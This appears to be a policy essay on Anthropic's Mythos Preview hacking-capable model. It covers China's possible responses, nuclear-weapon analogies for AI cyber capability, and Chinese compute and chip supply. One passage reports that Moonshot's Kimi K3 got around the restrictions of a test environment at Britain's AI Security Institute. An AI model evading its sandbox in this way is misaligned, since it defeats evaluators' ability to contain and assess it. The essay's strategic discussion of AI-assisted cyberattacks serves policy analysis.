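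In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change in policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". *Qiushi*'s editors were at least comfortable enough with the warning to repeat it word for word on their website on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

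Qing Yuan's essay covers problems related to Mythos but does not mention the model or Anthropic. Qing Yuan wrote that criminals had used AI in 2026 for automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities around the world. Qing Yuan also complained that countries have no common rules for reporting and disclosing software flaws, and wrote that in 2026 single flaws in widely used open-source models had harmed companies in dozens of countries, while conflicting rules delayed the response.

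Much of the essay is about rivalry between states. Qing Yuan blamed "certain countries" for repeated rounds of export controls and argued that the resulting distrust made it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments. Jeffrey Ding had made a similar prediction about chip controls. But the essay adds little evidence for his prediction, because Beijing wants the controls lifted and would probably make this argument whether or not it was true.

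Qing Yuan's essay expresses alarm about human survival but does not call for slower development. It recommends laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, as Xi had in a July speech. It also suggests starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That might build trust, but it would postpone work on the dangers the essay describes as most serious. Washington and Beijing had already gone further in September by agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents.

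Some leading Chinese developers are pursuing the kind of progress that worried Qing Yuan. The LessWrong post reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "a very plain idea".

### Release, license or lock down

Beijing will have to decide what to do when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Jie Tang, a Tsinghua University professor and founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that a Chinese company would build one by the end of 2026. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three ways the government might respond to such a model, with an imaginary Z.ai model called GLM 6 as the example.

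**Release.** Z.ai publishes the model's weights, the files needed to run it, and the government deals with the consequences afterwards. Officials had apparently let Z.ai release GLM-5.2, and Moonshot release Kimi K3, without close scrutiny. Xi had just praised openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. An open model could win customers worldwide for Chinese technology, but Chinese state companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity and might be among the first victims.

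Under **licensing**, ministries and important state companies get the model first, trusted private companies follow, and the public eventually receives a weakened version. Reuters had reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, argued that an open release would bring the Chinese government only diffuse benefits, such as a better image abroad and a weaker Western AI industry, but would harm a security establishment that does not want hacking tools to spread. Some Chinese developers had also begun to keep models closed to make money.

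**Lock down.** The Chinese government would keep the full model for itself indefinitely. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, including the nuclear weapons programme and Mao's hidden factories in remote regions. A model might be easier to hide than a factory because outsiders don't know how much computing power China has or what it is used for. But secrecy could be hard to maintain because China has few leading AI researchers, most of them know one another, and many have worked abroad.

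Zhang also cited a June statement by Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's economic planning agency, who promised stronger prevention of AI risks. The statement is evidence of tighter control of some kind but not of secrecy in particular, since Zhou also spoke of exploring international cooperation on AI oversight.

The four staff members who gave probabilities disagreed considerably:

| ChinaTalk staff member | Release | License | Lock down |
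|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

On average, the forecasters gave licensing a 45% chance, release about 33% and a lockdown about 23%. These are guesses by people who follow Chinese policy closely, and Zhang admitted that outsiders would not find out if her favoured outcome came about.

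Chinese companies continued to release their models openly over the summer. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou Li, September 2026) notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai had all published the weights of their latest leading models. It also says that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws. These releases make the first option look more likely than most of ChinaTalk's staff thought, but they don't settle the matter, because officials may not have regarded any of these models as equal to Mythos.

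To make that judgement, officials would need to test models for hacking ability before release. China requires AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch, but ChinaTalk saw no sign that the government checks new models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. In August, the month after its launch, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

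Late testing is a bigger problem for open models than for closed ones. A company that sells access over the internet can withdraw a dangerous model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Beijing could move from licensing to an open release but not back, so it would have to recognise a Mythos-level model before the developer published the weights.

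## Is Mythos comparable to an atomic bomb?

Others compared Mythos Preview to a nuclear weapon before Zhou Hongyi did. On 12 April 2026, five days after Anthropic's announcement, ChinaTalk published a discussion under the question "Has the A-bomb of cyber just been discovered?" Jordan Schneider, the host, put the question to the former officials Michael Sulmeyer and Ben Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic.

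Both guests thought Mythos was very important. Sulmeyer had spoken to one of the original developers of software in which Mythos found decades-old flaws, and heard "just silence on the other end". But neither guest adopted Schneider's comparison. They agreed that "it's still the same game", although Mythos would change how attackers and defenders play.

The comparison people choose affects the policies they favor. People who think of Mythos as a bomb tend to conclude that governments should deny it to rivals or build their own, while people who think of it as a better tool for an old contest pay more attention to fixing software flaws.

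### Sole possession

Schneider mentioned the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, then suggested a different precedent, the German submarine crews of 1942, who sank ships off the American coast almost at will. Sulmeyer said that if only one government had such a model, it could offer its leaders many more options for spying and attack. He said "it's pretty open season" while defenders don't know about a flaw.

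The submarine is a better comparison than the atomic bomb. The Germans lost their advantage when the Americans organised convoys, not when they got submarines. Similarly, an attacker with Mythos loses access when defenders repair their software, even if the defenders have no equivalent model.

Anthropic's monopoly was also much shorter than America's monopoly on the atomic bomb. By mid-May OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as Mythos Preview had at first. Anthropic was still ahead, because a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second exercise that no earlier model had. Both companies are American, so the United States kept its lead. But ChinaTalk cited forecasts that a Chinese model of the same class would arrive at the end of 2026 or in February 2027, which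 would make the American lead less than a year.

Another difference is that a company controlled Mythos in April 2026, whereas the US government controlled the bomb in 1945. When Schneider asked that month whether the government was allowed to use Mythos, Buchanan didn't know. A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was using the model.

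Buchanan compared Project Glasswing to the government's vulnerabilities equities process, in which officials decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying. He said Anthropic was trying to run an almost multinational version of that process from the private sector.

### Destructive power

An atomic bomb destroys a city no matter how well the city has prepared. An exploit works only if the target runs an unpatched copy of the flawed program, and it does serious damage only if something valuable depends on that program. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, written about a decade before Mythos, argued that cyber weapons were less destructive than a single nuclear weapon and less certain to cause destruction.

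The worst cyberattacks so far have been costly, but not on a nuclear scale. A ChinaTalk guest pointed out that the most damaging ones spread automatically. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, probably caused more than $10 billion in damage. Several recent hurricanes each caused more.

Automation does not guarantee a bigger effect, as two Russian attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply show. In 2015, hackers caused a blackout by hand. A year later they used an automated tool called Crash Override, and by the guest's account the power was out for only an hour or so. He thought Mythos might be able to take over the controllers that run industrial machinery, which Crash Override had failed to do, and that if it couldn't, the next model could.

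Sulmeyer divided a cyberattack into five stages: scouting the target, getting in, staying in, moving through the network and producing an effect. He expected AI to help at every stage, but perhaps least with the last. Mythos mainly improves the break-in, which makes it very different from the atomic bomb, whose inventors mainly improved the effect.

### Secrecy and deterrence

In The Diplomat (2020), Buchanan uses poker to distinguish signalling from shaping. Signalling means trying to change how an opponent plays a hand, for example by threatening war, while shaping means stacking the deck or stealing cards. Nuclear weapons are good for signalling because everyone understands the threat and nobody wants to see it carried out. Hacking is bad for signalling because it often requires secrecy and the victim may not be able to tell what an intrusion means.

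Sulmeyer asked Buchanan whether Mythos changed this, and Buchanan said it didn't. He said a state with such a model would find flaws nobody else knew about and would not want to "make a lot of noise about that". It would use the model for espionage or to quietly gain access to networks it might want to disrupt later.

Later reports on the NSA are consistent with his prediction. In June, Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations, with Anthropic engineers on site to help adapt it. The newspaper's sources expected it to be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. They didn't know whether the engineers were helping with live operations.

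The atomic comparison fails most clearly on secrecy. *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?* (2017) describes how quickly people recognised the bomb as extraordinary; Eleanor Roosevelt wrote about its implications in her newspaper column two days after Hiroshima. Publicity made the bomb more useful as a threat without weakening it as a weapon. But if the United States showed China an exploit to prove that it could shut down a Chinese power station, Chinese engineers would fix the flaw.

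A government can avoid this problem by advertising the model and keeping the flaws secret. Buchanan accepted that a model like Mythos has some "brandishing value" because it raises the status of the country that has it. The September warning from China's security minister, reported by Martin, gives this some support. But there is no public evidence that Beijing held back from an attack because of such a model. That same month, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argued in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States still lacked a credible deterrent to Chinese hacking.

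AI may even make deterrence harder. A government can threaten to retaliate only if it can work out who attacked it. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

Naveen Krishnan, a Harvard fellow and naval reserve intelligence officer, defends the nuclear comparison on other grounds, namely coercion. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, concedes that no zero-day has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon. But nuclear weapons also let a state force concessions that it could once have obtained only by winning a war, and he thinks Mythos offers a similar power to nearly anyone.

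Krishnan's argument fits ransomware gangs better than it fits rival states. These gangs do coerce people by hacking, locking up a victim's data and demanding payment. But they break in before they make the threat, so they don't have to reveal a flaw that the victim could still fix. A government that wants to prevent a war has to make its threat in advance. A Chinese strategist had similar doubts, which the Council on Foreign Relations summarised some years ago. He saw an advantage in being able to use cyber weapons repeatedly, but thought they were weak deterrents because nobody had used them in a real war, defenders might fix the flaws, and the effects could rebound on the attacker.

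To test Mythos's military value, Schneider asked whether a Ukraine with the model would fight very differently against a Russia without it, noting that cyberattacks had so far mattered little on the battlefield. Sulmeyer thought it could give Ukraine the advantage. He recalled that the invasion had opened with an attack on Viasat, a satellite communications company, but that Russia had done little to exploit it. Buchanan again pointed to intelligence and hidden access. Knowing an enemy's plans could save many lives, but neither guest suggested that Mythos would decide the war, whereas atomic bombs would clearly make a difference if only Ukraine had them.

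### Attack and defence

Defenders can repair software so that an attack no longer works, but they can't do the same for a city facing an atomic bomb. Sulmeyer therefore saw the contest as a race between exploiting flaws and patching them. Buchanan said attackers would clearly benefit if Anthropic released Mythos to everyone. He hoped for a transition in which defenders get access first, find most of the old flaws and learn to write secure new code. He called this a hope, not necessarily a prediction.

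The guests also stressed older precautions. Defenders design their own networks, so they can choose where to confront an attacker. An electricity company can separate the machines that control its equipment from the office computers that receive email without using AI. Many organisations know this but act only after an attack. One guest said American banks took security seriously only after Iranian attacks in 2012.

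Well before Mythos, scholars disagreed about whether AI would help cyber attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collected nine arguments that it would favour attackers and nine that it would favour defenders. In April 2026, Krishnan argued that it would favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to repair all of them, and because a company's approval procedures are much slower than a model.

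Lennart Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, took the other side. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is much better at detection. It makes attacks cheaper and faster but not necessarily more successful, especially against large organisations with good security. He gives three examples:

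- Xbow, an AI system, reached the top of a ranking of human hackers in 2025 with close to 1,000 reported flaws, but many of them were fairly basic.
- A Chinese state group had Claude do 80% to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and succeeded in only a few.
- Hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but needed more than 1,000 separate instructions. A month earlier, another group had stolen more than 15 times as much without AI.

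Maschmeyer's article appeared the day after the Mythos announcement, and its three examples all involve models weaker than Mythos Preview. He expected AI to become less useful as attackers moved from finding flaws to writing exploits. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, which is strong evidence against that part of his theory.

AISI's tests don't settle the question of deception, because its simulated networks had no active defenders. Maschmeyer thinks AI will be poor at hiding inside a well-guarded network. Sulmeyer expects it to be especially good at this, because it could learn what normal activity looks like and adapt as conditions change. The question matters a great deal for espionage, because a spy needs to remain undetected for months.

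Krishnan and Maschmeyer agree that slow patching could cancel the defenders' advantage. Early evidence is encouraging for companies that had Mythos. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that attackers exploited a smaller share of those companies' newly disclosed flaws, though he could not observe whether users installed the patches.

### Old machines and small attackers

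The defenders least able to use Mythos are often those with the most to repair. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls them "trailing-edge organisations", meaning poorly funded bodies with old systems that face stronger attackers but can't use AI defences. Krishnan's examples are water utilities and hospitals. Even with free access to the model, most would lack the staff to act on its findings. Some devices are hard to repair whatever the budget, because an engineer can't simply push an update to a pacemaker or shut down a nuclear reactor whenever a new patch appears.

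Krishnan wants the government to reserve part of Anthropic's usage credits for such operators, put one senior official in charge, and start a pilot programme for sharing information about flaws in the most dangerous sectors. His model is American aviation regulators, who can ground a whole fleet at once when they find an unsafe condition. Despite the nuclear reference in his piece's title, these are safety regulations that would be just as sensible if Mythos were nothing like a bomb.

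The atomic comparison is also misleading about who might attack. More than 80 years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because the materials are hard to make. Copying a finished AI model is far easier. Schneider listed several ways Anthropic could lose control of the capability, including a release by another company and a theft from Anthropic's servers. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) predicts that civilians will eventually be able to run autonomous attacks that only a restricted group can run now.

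ChinaTalk's guests thought Russia and China would probably use such a model to spy, and North Korea would use it to steal money. They thought terrorists would have the strongest reason to cause disruption, but one guest said Washington had come to rank them fifth among its priorities, behind those three countries and Iran. He described Voidlink, a ransomware operation from the beginning of 2026, as an early warning. It turned out to be the work of a very small group, perhaps one person, who had AI write the code.

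Maschmeyer also expects AI to add the most to the abilities of criminals who attack poorly defended targets, and little to those of elite intelligence agencies. Nuclear deterrence does not protect the victims of such crimes, because a ransomware gang has no cities to retaliate against and may be impossible to identify.

### Whether it is too late for norms

Sulmeyer worried that governments might already have missed their chance to agree on restraint in AI. Years earlier, Israeli colleagues had told him that the Americans had started negotiating norms for cyberspace too late. They said nobody wants to give up a technology once everyone relies on it. The best time to negotiate, in their view, is when one country has an advantage that others don't yet fully see, because the others will then give up options they don't value.

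Schneider added that chemical weapons were easier to renounce because they had not won the First World War for anyone. Hacking, by contrast, is useful every day. Buchanan thought the world was fortunate that AI had become dangerous in cybersecurity first, since governments could learn from that before models became equally good at biology. He doubted that the existing norm against biological weapons would restrain terrorists.

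The nuclear precedent gives more reason for hope than Sulmeyer's colleagues saw. Washington and Moscow signed their main arms-control treaties in the 1960s and afterwards, when both had large arsenals and neither had an advantage it could hide. But they could count missiles from satellites, and neither was using its missiles against the other during the talks. The United States and China constantly spy on each other's networks. They are more likely to agree to limit destructive attacks, which both rarely attempt, than to limit espionage.

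### Pandemics, uranium and missile casings

Schneider (2026) asked in the 17 April episode *WarTalk* whether a nuclear weapon or a pandemic was the better analogy for Mythos. The automated attacks of 2017 resembled a pandemic because they spread from one vulnerable machine to the next across borders. The comparison supports helping the weakest organisations and sharing patches even with rivals, because an infected network abroad can endanger one at home. It is misleading when applied to espionage, because spies choose their targets and try not to infect anyone else.

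Patel argued for withholding chips by comparing them, not models, to nuclear material. He told Huang that AI is like enriched uranium, with both good and bad uses, and that America doesn't send enriched uranium abroad even though it has more nuclear weapons than anyone. Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and replied, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves."

Huang's reply exposes a weakness in the comparison. China enriches its own uranium and has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so an American refusal to sell it uranium would not disarm it. Controls on nuclear material work best against countries that can't make their own. Neither the comparison nor Huang's reply settles whether China can make enough AI chips.

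Patel was also wrong about the trade, since the United States and other suppliers do sell low-enriched uranium abroad as reactor fuel, under agreements that allow for inspections. So the comparison, if accepted, supports licensed sales with checks on the buyer more than it supports a ban. Such checks are harder for chips, because inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but the same chip can train either a shopping assistant or a hacking model.

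Amodei made a harsher comparison three months before Mythos. At Davos in January 2026, he said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). TechRadar quotes the rest of the remark, in which the seller brags "that Boeing made the casings". Amodei was mocking the idea that a dangerous sale is good for America because the product contains American technology.

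The comparison to selling nuclear weapons is a fair reply to Huang's emphasis on the American technology stack, since supplying a component gives the supplier no control over its use. But it assumes that selling chips is as dangerous as selling nuclear weapons, which is disputed. Nuclear warheads have no civilian customers, whereas most buyers of AI chips aren't building weapons. The comparison supports a complete ban, and doesn't help an official decide whether to allow sales to a carmaker but not to a leading AI laboratory.

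When Patel repeated the remark, Huang said comparing AI to such things was "lunacy". He proposed talks with China as the remedy, and warned that frightening Americans into seeing AI as a nuclear bomb would make everybody hate it. Patel had made a more limited claim, that a chip "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind". Public fear of AI may well be harmful, but it doesn't affect whether extra chips would help Chinese hackers.

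Zhou's phrase "cyber nuclear weapon" supports another policy, that China should match the American model. OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that in the same speech he said Mythos had "democratised" cyberattacks. A Chinese equivalent might deter a rival state, but if the danger comes from anyone with a computer, it would help only by finding flaws so that someone can fix them. Even between states, two such models might not restrain governments as two nuclear arsenals do, because each government could simply spy more.

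### Mieke Eoyang on Chinese hardware

Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, argues in a guest article for ChinaTalk that if models like Mythos can expose hidden ways into a network, they might make some foreign products safer to buy. American officials fear that Beijing could spy through Chinese-made products or disable them, either because the manufacturer has built in a back door or because its knowledge of the design makes one easy to add later.

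In *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, Eoyang doubts that a back door could stay secret once buyers everywhere can examine products with models like Mythos. Spies could no longer count on having access when they needed it, and a manufacturer caught keeping a flaw open for its government would lose its customers' trust. She concludes that the United States should reconsider broad security bans on Chinese electric cars, drones and routers, and examine each producer's devices separately. China would have to change too, because it requires companies to report flaws to the government first, which is hard to reconcile with open repair.

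Schneider added two objections to the article. A 2027 model might create a back door that a 2026 model can't find, a particular danger if the customer keeps installing Chinese software updates. Many bans also protect American manufacturing, which would matter in a war even if every Chinese drone had perfectly secure software.

Updates are the bigger problem for Eoyang's argument. A manufacturer that can send new software to a car or router doesn't need a hidden flaw, because the update system already gives it a way in. A buyer could inspect the device thoroughly, find nothing wrong and still receive a malicious update later. Her proposal is most convincing for equipment that works without a connection to its manufacturer, or whose owner can test every update before installing it.

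## Does China have enough computing power for a Mythos-level model?

China probably has enough compute to train a model like Mythos Preview, as Huang argued in his April 2026 debate with Patel. But Patel was right that China has far less compute than the United States for the other work of building such models and for running them. Both men also used unreliable figures.

### How much compute Mythos Preview took

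Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used for Mythos. Huang called the amount "fairly mundane" and Ben Buchanan said it was huge "by all accounts", but neither gave a figure. Huang may not have known the amount well, because Anthropic does much of its work on chips from Google and Amazon. Buchanan's wording suggests he was relying on what others had said.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the closest thing to an official figure on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,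 2026), relayed a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks such as programming.

Kaplan's statement may not apply to Mythos Preview. He said "most," and an unusually large model is a likely exception. It is also unclear whether he counted Mythos Preview as released, since access to it is restricted. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of AI models from hardware and prices, replied to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10²⁶. He supposed 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, the later public model, to work through the implications.

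A rough calculation for Mythos itself gives a similar result. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that the model has about 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and that perhaps 800 billion of them are active, meaning used to process each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Nesov's latest guess for the Claude Opus models is 60 training tokens per active parameter. At the same ratio, Mythos would have been trained on 48 trillion tokens, which would take 6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (4.8 × 10¹³), or about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Every input is an outsider's guess, so the true figure could easily be twice as high or half as high.

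### One training run, worked through

Suppose that the run took 10²⁶ operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it averages 40% of its full speed. The number of chips needed is then the total number of operations divided by what one chip completes:

chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × seconds of training)

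Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer would need about 32,000 chips. If the chips were a third to a half as fast, as Patel estimated for Huawei's 910C, it would need 64,000 to 96,000. Training for 180 days instead of 90 would halve these numbers, and poor software that cut the average speed to 20% of peak would double them.

At least one Chinese site is large enough. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing hardware needed to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100 chip. The table applies the same assumptions to larger training runs, since Mythos may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

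| Operations | H100-class chips for a 90-day run | Chips half to a third as fast | Time if Horinger did nothing else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 64,000–96,000 | 36 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 190,000–290,000 | 107 days |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 640,000–960,000 | almost a year |

Huang's main claim passes this test unless Mythos needed far more compute than outsiders think. The compute required also falls as methods improve. Nesov thinks techniques that became available in 2026 let developers get about three times as much from each operation. A Chinese laboratory that discovered or copied them could match a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁶.

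Having the chips does not guarantee a successful training run. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, but thinks they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

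Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has since trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. With Patel's ratio and the assumptions above, such a cluster would complete between 5 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than half of what the example requires. If the claim is true, Chinese engineers have solved much of the problem that DeepSeek could not.

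### Experiments and failed runs

The final training run is a small part of a leading developer's spending. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the 32,000-chip run would cost about $140 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even a run three times the size would cost about $420 million, or only about 4% of that quarter's spending. This may be why Huang and Buchanan described the same run so differently, since a sum that is modest for Anthropic would be enormous for almost anybody else.

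Much of the remaining money pays for serving customers, but developers also spend heavily on research. They test many ideas on smaller models before a large run, and some large runs fail. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) notes that failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A laboratory with barely enough chips for one run cannot quickly retry a failed run and can do little other research while a run is under way.

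Huang told Patel that most advances in AI came from better algorithms, and that China's "army" of researchers was therefore its fundamental advantage. Kaplan also credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in what models can do, but he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how researchers and compute combine, by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

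software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If both devote the same share to research, the formula implies that the Chinese laboratory needs 2.8 times as much research labour to keep up. Half of the world's researchers, the share Huang attributed to China, would fall well short of that advantage. If a Chinese laboratory doubled its research compute without hiring anyone, its software progress would speed up by 37%. This supports Patel's view that extra chips help even a developer that already has enough for one run. The exponents are only rough estimates, but any reasonable version of the formula includes both compute and labour.

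### Running the model

Running Patel's thousand AI hackers would take about 200 chips, and running his million would take about 200,000, if the model has 800 billion active parameters and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 1.6 × 10¹² operations for a model of this size, so each chip can process 250 tokens a second. That is enough for five AI agents working at 50 tokens a second each.

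Even a small company could run a thousand copies if it had the model, but a million would take more than twice Horinger's capacity. The Chinese government could still get that many chips by taking them from other users, so a chip shortage may not prevent a large campaign. The estimate is low, because chips usually run less efficiently when a model writes its answer one token at a time. At a quarter of the assumed speed, a million copies would need 800,000 chips.

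Parrack argues that the United States' larger stock of chips would let it run several AI defenders for every AI attacker China could field. The extra defenders would help with finding flaws and watching networks, but not with installing repairs.

### How many chips China makes

When Patel asked how many AI chips Huawei had shipped in its record year, Huang answered, "A ton. Millions." Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Neither estimate reaches the "millions" Huang claimed for a single year, though the two total 2.3 million.

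Chip counts understate Nvidia's lead because its chips are much faster. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) summarise this in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* as roughly 25 times less compute. These estimates are quite uncertain, but even at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei, it produces only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

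Huang also said that Anthropic had far fewer chips than the "millions" he credited to Huawei. Anthropic's total is not public, but one of its suppliers, Broadcom, ships far more chips than Huawei makes. Broadcom helps Google make its TPU chips and shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, as many as Huawei made in all of 2025. Those TPUs provided 2 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Not all of them go to Anthropic, because Google keeps many or rents them to others.

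Huang mixes up two kinds of chip when he claims that China has "over-capacity". China makes a large share of the world's mainstream chips, which go into products such as cars and appliances, but the factories that make them cannot simply switch to advanced AI chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad in September because it could not meet demand at home, which a company with spare capacity would not need to do.

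He was closer to the truth when he said that China's 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200. Huawei's new Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed and similar memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory). That is good enough to train a strong model. But Hopper first shipped in 2022, and on paper Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 series.

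Patel's ratio of a third to a half is about right for the 950DT but too low for the 910C, the chip he named. Epoch's totals imply that the 910C has about 80% of the H100's arithmetic speed, and the H200 is no faster than the H100 on that measure. The older Huawei chip's better performance is awkward for Huang's argument because TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, whereas Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, for the 950. Large processors are more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature production line, so Huawei probably made the 950's processors smaller to get more usable ones from SMIC.

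### The memory shortage

Huang told Patel that China had "plenty" of HBM2, an older type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI chip makers stack this memory in layers beside the processor to supply it with data faster. Epoch considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production.

Chinese companies did have a lot of it for a while. They built up a stockpile of more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of Huawei's production for the year shows how few of the chips use Chinese HBM:

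| Huawei chip | Estimated production in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---:|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, since Huawei already makes half its chips with slower memory, but it shows how much Huang's "plenty" depended on foreign supplies.

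Patel thought Nvidia's newest chips could have almost ten times the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips, though he said he didn't have the numbers to hand. Nvidia's B300 moves 8 terabytes a second, twice as much as Huawei's 950DT and five times as much as its 950PR. Patel's figure fits only a comparison with Rubin, the generation Nvidia planned to ship in the second half of 2026, which moves 22 terabytes a second. Arithmetic speed would have supported his argument better, because Huawei's best chips are much further behind in that than in bandwidth.

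Bandwidth still affects what each Chinese chip is good for. A model has to load its active parameters from memory to write each token, so a chip with slow memory writes slowly. Reading a prompt depends less on bandwidth because the chip can process many tokens at once. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading and the 950DT for writing. A hacking agent reads far more code than it writes, so the more plentiful 950PR may be more useful for finding flaws than its bandwidth suggests.

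Epoch's long-range estimates support Patel's belief that a lead in chips is largest, relative to China's own production, in the next few years. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, over ten times its 2026 output but still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Electricity and networking as substitutes

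Huang asked, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free?" Cheap electricity does help a country use inefficient chips, and China has plenty of it. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's huge power construction programme could help it narrow the gap in AI. American companies often have to wait for power, so Huang is right that they have a stronger reason to want efficient chips.

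But more electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. To build a cluster with ten times as many chips, Huawei has to manufacture ten times as many, with ten times as much memory. Free power would not save it much money either. Horinger uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion to build. At an assumed eight cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $120 million a year, less than 2% of the construction cost.

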